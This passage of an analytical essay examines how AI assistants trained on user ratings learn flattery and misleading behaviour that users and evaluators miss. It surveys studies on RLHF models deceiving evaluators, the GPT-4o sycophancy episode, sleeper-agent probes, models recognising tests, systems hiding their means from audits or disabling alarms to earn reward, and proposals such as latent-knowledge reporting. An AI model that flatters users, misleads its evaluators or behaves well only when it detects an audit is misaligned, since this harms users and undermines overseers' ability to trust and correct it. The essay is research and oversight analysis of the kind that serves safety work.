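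The experiments therefore give stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A better estimate of the size would require following real users of a chatbot trained on their ratings and comparing them with users of one trained differently. Williams and colleagues did not do this because repeatedly releasing and retraining such a model would be expensive and could harm people. A company that already trains on user ratings could more easily make the comparison, but it would need to measure what happened to users after the conversation as well as how they rated it.

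## Why the harm goes unnoticed

The harm to the café owner went unnoticed for four reasons. She enjoyed the advice and did not feel its influence, so she had no reason to complain. Someone checking the conversation for quality might have liked the answer for the same reason she did. The advice that harmed her also raised the company's ratings. The losses came late, and by the time the café closed, nobody connected them with a chatbot. There is evidence that each of these happens, but it is harder to show that they happen because the system is unaware, as the third premise suggests.

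### Advice that feels objective

In their experiments on personal disputes, Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the disapproving model "objective" about as often as the flattering one. People therefore could not tell which model they had used from how impartial its advice felt.

A friendly tone isn't a reliable warning sign either. In one of the team's experiments, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged the post's real writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or didn't, in the style of a close friend or of a machine. Answers that took the writer's side made participants feel more in the right, and the style made no difference to that judgement. A user watching for gushing praise would therefore have missed the machine-like answers that took the writer's side.

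An assistant can also mislead people through the examples it chooses. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule about sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Those who saw random examples of the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who got their examples from an unmodified GPT model. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that when an assistant picks examples that fit the user's guess, even a rational user becomes more confident in the guess while learning little about the real rule. Nothing seems wrong to the user because the examples keep fitting the guess.

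Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such effects in real use. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain worked. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or hand the AI decisions that depended on her values. They call this "disempowerment potential", rather than disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows a user's values or what she did next.

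In some transcripts, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of them kept believing the theories. In others, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those in which users had adopted false beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values received a much smaller share. Users complained about harm they recognised, but those who held false beliefs didn't know the beliefs were false.

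These transcripts can't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Users usually asked for the validation they received, and some may have wanted to defer to the AI.

### Evaluators with the same weakness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether careful evaluators would catch what users miss, using human evaluators and tasks with known answers.

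In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements. They judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

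The team trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgements on the same kind of question, and the other from a reward model based on ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

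| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models became only slightly more accurate in all three cases. In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, nearly all the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged the reading answers less accurately than chance.

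The evaluators remained careful, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied more on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In the reading task, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

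The imperfect reward seems to be the cause, because models the team trained on true correctness misled people far less often and also became more accurate. The time limits presumably made the problem worse, since nobody could read the whole passage carefully in three minutes. More time or better tools might have helped. But public feedback often comes from people who spend even less time on an answer, and Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples can be fooled in the same way.

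### Ratings that rise with the harm

In Sharma's data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. A company that looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to worry. The ratings applied to whole conversations, however, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers.

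OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how such ratings can mislead a company that tests its models in several ways. In its shorter account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May 2025, it added that the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was only one of several changes, including others to the use of memory and recent data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

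The company's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do with the model.

A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it, but the test was not an independent check. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, and the same kind of click had helped to train the update. In the simplified model of a rating, *r* = *u* + *b*, both training and testing used *r*. The test could confirm that users were pleased, but it couldn't show whether the help or the flattery pleased them.

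OpenAI had not specifically asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company launched the update despite their impression that something was off, because the numbers were favourable and trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Two days after the release, the company was convinced from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. The next day it began a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours.

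Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to improve its A/B tests, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change should help when people later regret advice they followed, but it would help less with people like the Claude users who went on believing in conspiracies.

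The company found the problem without any report from the model, but it was reacting to a sudden change. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the faulty update. Given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models said on average that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Such frequent disagreement suggests that a good deal of flattery had become normal, although Reddit users can misjudge a dispute.

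An assistant may also get worse without its user ratings falling. In the study by Naveed and Fain, participants' ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini and the versions instructed to flatter. Anyone who compared these versions by user ratings alone would have missed how much less accurate the most sycophantic one was under pressure.

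Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for the answers it scored highest did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering answers.

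### Harm that is rare, small or late

Severe distortion of beliefs was a risk in 0.076% of the Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Because software made up about 40% of all use, an average across all conversations would look reassuring.

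Rare harm is hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the severe cases and raises a false alarm on only 1% of other conversations. The share of its alarms that are correct is

(0.00076 × 0.9) / (0.00076 × 0.9 + 0.99924 × 0.01) ≈ 0.064

so about 94 of every 100 alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%.

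Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found that real detectors face this problem. They set up small language models to slip ten kinds of covert influence into their answers, such as undisclosed advertising and false claims of consensus. They made the influence fairly obvious to give the detectors a good chance, but simple classifiers still did badly when it appeared in unfamiliar contexts. Larger language models acting as judges either overwhelmed auditors with false alarms or missed rare cases.

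The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about Sharma's figures. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors could account for most of the 0.076%. The team checked its classifier against human ratings and found that over 95% of its judgements were within one severity level, but that doesn't rule out an error rate this small. On the other hand, the team could study only single conversations. Someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so, so the team thinks its counts of actual harm are probably too low.

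Other effects are too small to notice in any one conversation. In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI at all. People generally preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It seems to have come from feeling understood by the AI, not from greater certainty. Whether it counts as harm depends partly on the advice people would otherwise have received, but a company reading individual transcripts would probably never see it.

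### Measuring outcomes without asking the system

A company can find out whether a system harms people by measuring what happens to them, even if the system doesn't understand its own strategy. In a randomised holdout, the company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on an older version, or without the assistant, and later compares them with the other users. In a delayed survey, it asks people about the advice after they have lived with the results. An outcome audit checks facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice, such as whether the cafés whose owners consulted the assistant are still open.

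Several of the studies above worked this way on a small scale. Wen's team had the correct answers, so it could tell that evaluators were approving wrong ones. The number experiment had a known rule, and the three-week trial randomly assigned people to different assistants. None of these methods required a model to explain how it influenced anyone.

The main practical limit on a holdout is its size. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of *d* standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, as in the three-week trial, requires about 440 people per group. If an assistant harms only 2% of its users, as in one of Williams's simulations, and makes them worse off by a full standard deviation, the average effect is only 0.02 standard deviations, and each group needs about 40,000 people. If it harms one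 user in 1,000 just as badly, each group needs about 16 million.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the faulty update, so OpenAI could conceivably have run even the largest of these comparisons, but few outsiders could attempt them. Carroll and colleagues note that it is difficult to monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it because the findings might damage their reputation. Companies also have commercial reasons not to investigate too closely, since flattery can attract and keep users.

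Holdouts and audits can reveal harm that the system doesn't represent, but only if someone has thought to measure that harm or something closely related. OpenAI's A/B test compared groups of users, much as a holdout does, but it measured whether people liked the assistant. A delayed survey would have the same weakness if the advice had left people with false beliefs that they still held. An audit of cafés would miss the damage that flattery did to a marriage.

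### How much the system's unawareness matters

Harm can also go unnoticed when the system, or someone behind it, knows how the harm is caused. Most participants in Sabour's trial never mentioned suspecting the agents that had been instructed to manipulate them. Srivastav and colleagues wrote the instructions for covert influence themselves, yet their detectors still had trouble finding it. An assistant that deliberately hides its influence could be harder to catch than one that is unaware of it, because it could behave well whenever it suspected an audit.

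One piece of evidence suggests that unintended deception is harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a tool for detecting signs of bad behaviour in a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used this method on a "sleeper agent", a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3% at distinguishing the flawed code, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. It did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF model, even after they had tried to improve the probe.

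The probe detected the deception planted in the sleeper agent but missed the deception that arose in the RLHF model's training. This may be because the sleeper agent internally represented that it was doing something different from normal, while the RLHF model did not. But the two models also differed in other ways, and the probe may have suited one better, so the result doesn't show that unawareness was the reason.

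The third premise therefore needs to be narrower. Harm tends to go unnoticed when the people and metrics supervising a system respond to the same bias that the system exploits, and nobody measures the outcome in another way. The system's unawareness removes one possible source of warning, though it doesn't cause this gap in supervision. The missing warning matters little when people can easily check the outcome, as with a wrong answer to a factual question, but more when the harm is rare or delayed, or when the system might have reported an outcome nobody had thought to measure.

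## The case for systems that report their means to supervisors

A supervisor who reads the flattering assistant's answers and marks down the bad ones can't penalise flattery that she doesn't recognise. Reading more answers won't help if she misjudges them all for the same reason. She needs information that the answers don't contain, and the system that produced them may have some of it.

### Informed oversight

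A supervisor who rewards a system for its actions has to know enough about how it chose them to reward the right ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the informed oversight problem. In one of his examples, a system is supposed to paint original pictures, but its supervisor can't tell an original from a copy if she has never seen the picture it copies. If the system keeps pictures in an external memory, she can check which ones it looked at, but she has no record of this if its network absorbed the pictures during training.

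A system that defends a company's computers is a more worrying case. If the company rewards it whenever no attack is detected, it can earn the reward as reliably by disabling the alarms as by stopping the attackers. An engineer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still miss this, because she may not understand what the bits do.

A supervisor could refuse to reward anything she doesn't understand, but this would rule out some useful actions. A system trained on more data than anyone could read will find actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a company that rules them out may lose to one that doesn't. The rule is also hard to apply, since even ordinary honest advice has consequences that nobody fully understands.

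Reading the system's reasoning would help expose a trick only if the reasoning mentioned it, and training can produce tricks that the reasoning never mentions. Suppose the assistant opens its answers with a remark about the user's courage, which it treats as a matter of style, and supervisors overrate such answers. Someone who read its reasoning would find nothing wrong, because the habit came from training, which reinforced whatever scored well. The company could compare saved versions of the assistant to find out when the habit began, but the finished assistant could contribute little to that investigation of its training.

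### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a system that does have the relevant information. In their example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to follow. A predictor estimates what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a video people would like. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good.

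The owner could install more cameras, but the AI would then search for plans that fool more cameras. Christiano and colleagues prefer to question the predictor. They argue that it must represent the tampering in some form to predict what the camera would show afterwards. If it could truthfully answer whether the diamond was still on its pedestal, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the theft worked.

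To get such answers, they add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the right answer, such as clumsy tampering by a weaker AI. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on these cases:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
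- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The two disagree only where a person would be wrong, and the training cases include no such situations. Both therefore get the same score, so it is unclear which one training would produce. If people make some mistakes in labelling the cases, training favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a chatbot that works like the simulator. When a user asks it for a superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on the groups he already dislikes, and he is impressed. In the café case, a human simulator would deny that the assistant's answer was flattery if the supervisor had not noticed the flattery.

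A reporter trained on cases that fool people but have a known answer could still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows. To create these training cases, one person could operate the vault, deceive the observers and then record what really happened. The reporter could do well on them by imitating a tireless observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, though Christiano and colleagues suspect that this could take far more computation than training the predictor did.

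The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the answers a person would consider possible.

These failures are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that work however capable AI becomes. A method that fails this standard might still work well on today's assistants. They also hoped for significant progress within a year. More than four years later, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do safety research and warns that people may be unable to evaluate the arguments behind the agents' output. Scalable oversight is the supervision of work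 that people can't reliably judge for themselves. The paper considers it one of the leading candidates for dealing with this problem, but finds that it faces new challenges when applied to automated safety research.

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of the reporter only if the model knows that the answer is wrong. For the argument about unaware systems, this restriction matters more than the worst-case standard. The reflex version of the assistant knows nothing about why its phrases work, so even a perfect reporter would have no explanation to pass on.

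Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to concrete questions about the world. A company with a direct translator could ask whether the café was likely to close within a year, and perhaps whether praise would please the café's owner. It could not expect to learn whether something she wouldn't approve of had influenced her decision. The researchers think that question needs a more ambitious method than those they explore, and they don't plan to ask the AI about subtle manipulation at all.

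Their alternative is to compare possible futures. Suppose a man watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later he devotes himself to making paperclips. He can find nothing wrong with how he reached this decision. But other advertisements had seemed just as acceptable beforehand, and almost all the versions of him who saw those think a world full of paperclips would be bad. This is a reason to distrust his conclusion, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can mislead. For example, if most kinds of atmosphere slowly drove people mad, a sane person breathing ordinary air would look like the exception.

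The comparison requires good predictions of what people will come to think, but not an account of the system's means. So some researchers who have thought hard about getting honest answers from AI would not rely on a system's report of its means to catch the subtlest manipulation. The case for such reports is stronger where a supervisor would object at once if she knew what the system knew.

### What a useful report contains

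"This answer supports the user" may be true of flattery and of good advice alike, so a supervisor learns nothing from it. A useful report has to look different for the two. For the café owner, it might contain the following:

- Expected effect: She will feel more confident and will be more likely to sign the lease.
- Means: Most of the expected rating comes from praising her courage, and little comes from the comments on her plan.
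- Rejected alternative: A draft warning that the rent would leave no profit in an ordinary month had a lower expected rating.
- Uncertainty: She may already have checked the rent, and the estimate of her reaction comes from only two messages.

The rejected draft may be the most useful part, because the supervisor can read both answers and decide which one the café owner should have received, without needing a theory of flattery. From the statement about means, she can learn why the system chose the worse answer, which helps her look for the same problem elsewhere. If the company also audits outcomes, she can compare the expected effect with what users later do. Over many reports, she can check the stated uncertainty in the same way. If the system's estimates are accurate, about 70% of the users it gives a 70% chance of signing a lease will sign one.

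A system can report some of this information without being aware of its means. The predictor version of the assistant drafts several answers and estimates their ratings, so it could supply the rejected draft without representing why users would like it less. A company whose system compares drafts could record the rejected ones today, but the reflex version has no drafts to disclose.

### An audit with invented numbers

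How much such reports could help depends on how accurately they identify bad replies. In an example with invented numbers, an assistant writes 100,000 replies, of which 2%, or 2,000, exploit a bias. The company can review 500. A random sample of that size contains about 10 bad replies, and if reviewers recognise 20% of the bad replies they see, they find about 2.

Now suppose the system flags replies that it expects to succeed by questionable means. It flags 60% of the bad replies (1,200) and 5% of the good ones (4,900), so nearly 20% of the 6,100 flagged replies are bad. If the company draws its 500 from the flagged replies, reviewers see about 98 bad ones. The reason attached to each flag might also help reviewers recognise the bad replies.

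| Replies reviewed | Bad replies among the 500 | Share recognised | Bad replies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Flagged, no reason given | 98 | 20% | 20 |
| Flagged, with a helpful reason | 98 | 50% | 49 |
| Flagged by a system whose flags carry no information | 10 | 20% | 2 |

Most of the gain comes from directing supervisors to the replies most likely to be bad. The flags miss 800 bad replies, and four in five flags are false alarms, but they still increase the number of bad replies found tenfold. Over-cautious flagging would shrink this gain. If the system flagged 20% of good replies instead of 5%, the 500 replies checked would include only about 29 bad ones.

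In the last row, the system flags good and bad replies at the same rate, so its flags do no better than a random draw. They also do no better at finding bad replies that work by means the system doesn't represent. Suppose half of the bad replies are of this kind and the system flags them no more often than good ones. The 500 flagged replies would then include about 54 bad ones of the kind it represents, but only 4 or 5 of the other kind, slightly fewer than a random sample would. A company that reviewed only flagged replies might conclude that it had the problem under control while learning almost nothing about half of it, so it should keep part of its audit random.

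A system that concealed its means would make matters worse. If it flagged only 1% of bad replies and the usual 5% of good ones, the 500 would contain about 2 bad replies, and reviewers would probably recognise none.

### Reports that learn to please

A system can come to conceal its means even if it didn't start out wanting to. Christiano considered rewarding a system both for how highly the supervisor rates its action and for how informative its explanation is. William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the rating.

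Suppose a supervisor gives a flattering answer 9 points with a vague explanation but only 4 with an honest one, and gives a frank answer 6. If an informative explanation adds 2 points, the frank answer gets 8, still less than the 9 for vaguely explained flattery. The bonus would have to exceed 3 points for the frank answer to score higher. But someone has to judge how informative each explanation is, and a supervisor who could tell what the assistant had left out would hardly need the explanation. Such judgements could fail in a similar way to those of Wen's evaluators, who approved more wrong answers after the model had trained on approval.

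Penalties create a similar problem. In the invented audit, the company reviews only flagged replies, so a bad reply without a flag is never caught. If the company trains the system on the results of these reviews, the system can avoid every penalty by flagging nothing. To prevent this, the company would have to review some unflagged replies and punish undisclosed means more heavily than disclosed ones. It could also keep the reports out of training and use them only to decide what to investigate.

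Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes larger penalties when detection is less likely. If a bad reply gains *g* points and the chance of catching it is *p*, the penalty must exceed *g*/*p* for the reply to lose points on average. In the random audit, reviewers catch 2 of 2,000 bad replies, so the penalty must be more than 1,000 times the gain. With informative flags and reasons, they catch 49, and a penalty about 41 times the gain is enough.

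Large penalties depend on reviewers judging replies accurately. If reviewers wrongly condemn 1% of the good replies in a random audit, they punish about 5 good replies along with the 2 bad ones, and the system may learn mainly to avoid whatever looks suspicious. Saunders also assumes that the company can describe a set of hints, at least one of which would expose any concealment, and that the system correctly models the changed rewards. An unaware system might not model them at all, and its training would rarely include a penalty it could learn from.

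Training may not always corrupt reports, and some training methods aim to reward truthful ones directly. But a company can't conclude that reports are faithful just because its supervisors are satisfied with them.

### Explanations that manipulate

Wang argued in 2022 that even accurate disclosure may manipulate people. Wang's example is the FICO score, which more than 90% of lenders in the United States use to judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan. The public can find out what data the score depends on, including whether people pay their bills on time. Wang argues that people who learn this come to see the score's standards as natural and necessary, adapt to them, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair, which suits the lenders.

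Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, agrees that transparency can manipulate people but rejects Wang's explanation that it does so by exploiting their vulnerabilities. A tendency to follow norms is part of ordinary social life, and it is unclear why it should count as a vulnerability. If the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone published its criteria. Disclosure may not free people from it, but Klenk sees no evidence that secrecy would leave them better off.

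In his view, whether a disclosure is manipulative depends on why the company chose that way of disclosing. A company might explain its algorithm in videos because people learn well from them, or because videos make a good impression. The disclosure is manipulative only in the second case, even if the videos are the same. The company's reason for being open doesn't settle the question, because a company that sincerely considers openness its duty can still choose a manipulative way of providing it.

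By this standard, even an entirely true report of means would be manipulative if the system had learned to write it only from its supervisors' approval. Klenk suggests judging someone's motives by which of the available means of influence they chose, since some reveal reasons better than others. An auditor could similarly check whether the system put the rejected draft at the top of its report or left it out.

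Wang's concern may also apply to the supervisors. Someone who reads thousands of reports stating that an answer "builds the user's confidence" could stop asking whether it should. The company can test for this by mixing in replies it knows to be good or bad and showing the system's reasons to only half the supervisors. If those who see the reasons recognise fewer bad replies, the reasons are making supervision worse.

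In the invented audit, 98 of the 500 flagged replies are bad, so the company still finds more than the random audit's 2 as long as reviewers recognise more than about 2% of the bad ones. Persuasive reasons would have to cut recognition to a tenth of its original level to cancel the benefit of the flags. That holds only while the flags are informative, and a system that learned to write reassuring reasons might well learn to flag the wrong replies too.

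### What reporting costs

If reading the system's reason for each flag doubles the time per reply, the company can review only 250 flagged replies, which contain about 49 bad ones. If reviewers recognize half of those, they find about 25, still more than the 20 they would find by reading 500 flagged replies without reasons. Reading the reasons is no longer worthwhile once it makes a review take more than two and a half times as long.

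Computation may be a smaller problem, because the company doesn't need a full report on every reply. If a report takes ten times as much computation as a reply, writing one for all 100,000 replies would multiply the total by eleven, while writing one for only the 500 under review would add 5%. The flags must take little computation, because they have to cover every reply. However, a system asked for a report afterwards may reconstruct its reasons instead of recording them. Requiring reports beforehand can change the system's behaviour, as Williams's team found when it added a scratchpad to its booking model.

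The loss in performance is harder to estimate. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without it, because they expect competitors to skip any method that needs much more. They doubt that explanations will always require so little extra computation. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A company that accepted only predictions that could be explained would have to give up some accurate ones.

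How much this matters depends on the task. Biologists can use an unexplained prediction of a protein's shape because they can check it in the laboratory, but the café owner can check the advice she gets only by opening the café. An assistant that had to disclose its flattery might lose a few ratings, but a company that cares about helping users shouldn't want ratings earned that way.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

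Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act require transparency and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, grading students and judging people's creditworthiness, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. A European counterpart of the FICO score would normally count as high-risk, while a general assistant that comments on business plans probably wouldn't. Other parts of the Act impose transparency duties too, for example on chatbots and general-purpose models.

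Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The instructions must also describe any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How far these measures must go depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

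The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Neither article requires a system to state how it expects an output to affect someone, or which alternatives it rejected. Reporting this information could help a provider meet both articles, especially the duty to let people interpret output and notice unexpected behaviour. But a provider could also try to comply with good instructions, monitoring tools and a way to stop the system. Reports would carry the risk of automation bias, which Article 14 addresses, because a supervisor can rely too much on a system's explanation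 as well as its answer.

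## The case for keeping systems unaware

An assistant that can report how it flatters people must represent the fact that flattery works, and it could use that fact to flatter them better. Some writers on AI safety therefore want to build systems that lack such knowledge. They accept that AI can manipulate people, but they think the worst danger comes from systems that predict the effects of their own outputs. Gorman and Armstrong's warning about knowledge of human irrationality supports this view.

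### What foresight adds

Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposed a system with no concept of itself, and in the discussion below the post he distinguished two levels of optimisation. At Level 1, a system finds useful actions by chance and tends to repeat them, as a population of bacteria does. At Level 2, it takes useful actions from the start because it can plan. Byrnes acknowledges that bacteria can do impressive things but thinks Level 1 is much easier to control. A program that can find useful actions only by chance is very unlikely to seize the power grid to avoid being switched off, because that takes a long series of steps.

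Unawareness protects people well against long schemes but poorly against flattery, which takes a single step. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful strategy takes five steps, an unaware system takes each by chance one time in ten, and the reward comes only at the end. The system will complete the strategy in one conversation out of 100,000. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would do so about 1,000 times a day, which gives training plenty of examples to reinforce. If the strategy takes 20 steps, the same chatbot would complete it about once in 2.7 billion years, unless some of the earlier steps earned rewards of their own. A system that can plan would not have to find the steps by chance.

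A system that can tell a test from real use, and can foresee what its developers will do with the result, could behave well only while they are watching. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Newer models may do better. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but it can't deliberately cheat in tests if it can't recognise them.

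An unaware system can still pass a test and misbehave afterwards. Williams's team trained a model to treat users differently according to their favourite colour. Training could similarly teach a model to behave well only when it sees the typical wording of a test. But that model would stop behaving well as soon as the testers changed their wording, whereas a system that plans could adapt.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

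An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn to predict missing pieces of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned in roughly this way. The oracle would build a detailed model of the world in which nothing is marked as the oracle itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer, but it would not conclude that it was that project.

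People would question the oracle indirectly. To look for a cancer treatment, they would have a program search its model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. If the scenario describes a scientist who combines two therapies, they can try that combination. The oracle doesn't pick the scenario for its effect on people, because nothing in its model connects its answers with their reactions. Byrnes concludes that manipulation, deception and self-preservation seem impossible for such a system.

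He acknowledged that this could go wrong if the scenario left out a fatal side effect because the program treated it as an irrelevant detail. He proposed asking more questions, such as how the therapy would likely affect lifespan, and expected answers that might be wrong but would not be manipulative. He presented all this as preliminary brainstorming.

### Can anyone build it?

One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably avoid the dangers of a system with goals, but thought nobody knew how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a powerful learner may acquire this knowledge without anyone intending it to. Byrnes then withdrew one of his main examples, an idealised computer that searches for the best predictive algorithm, because the algorithm it finds could have a concept of itself even if the search has none.

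Byrnes hoped engineers could label some variables as knowledge of the world and others as knowledge of the system itself, then prove that the two never mix. This might work for a conventional program, but a trained neural network has no such labels, so engineers would first have to find where it stores each kind of knowledge.

John_Maxwell (2019) was more hopeful in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, arguing that a learning algorithm doesn't automatically gain knowledge of itself, just as having a brain doesn't teach people neuroscience. It may treat data about itself like any other data. A commenter objected that training favours simple models. A system that needs to make predictions and also to describe how it makes them could save space by using the same machinery for both, and would then in effect have identified itself. Both sides relied on general reasoning, and neither could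 point to an experiment with a relevant system.

Rubi and Johannes, who studied the problem in an AI safety mentoring programme, call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every effect of its predictions when choosing them. They consider such an oracle ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely. Removing the relevant facts from the training data would be difficult, since an oracle might infer its own existence just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

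Other critics doubted that unawareness would be enough even if engineers could guarantee it. Natural selection has no model of itself, yet it produces organisms that protect themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied that DNA records what worked in evolution, while his oracle would have no record linking its actions to their consequences. But that record could exist outside the oracle. If many groups run oracles and shut down the ones that disappoint them, oracles whose errors happen to make people keep them running will become more common, even though no oracle has learned from its own survival.

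Byrnes compared this with engineers copying the cameras they like best, a kind of optimisation that worries nobody. The comparison is fair if users can check an oracle's answers as they can check a photograph. It is less reassuring if a wrong answer can still please people, because the people choosing between oracles would then have the same weakness as Wen's evaluators.

### What the oracle's safety depends on

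The flattering assistant learned to flatter because it was trained on users' ratings. Byrnes's oracle learns from recorded data, not from people's reactions to it, and he considers it incompatible with reinforcement learning. His proposal therefore avoids the situation in the first premise, where training on human reactions rewards exploiting biases. It does not dispute the second premise. In fact, his Level 1 describes how a system can come to exploit a bias without representing that it does so.

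Much of the oracle's safety would come from the lack of feedback, regardless of what it knew about itself. If a company trained the same system on approval ratings, the system could become the reflex version of the assistant and flatter people while remaining entirely unaware.

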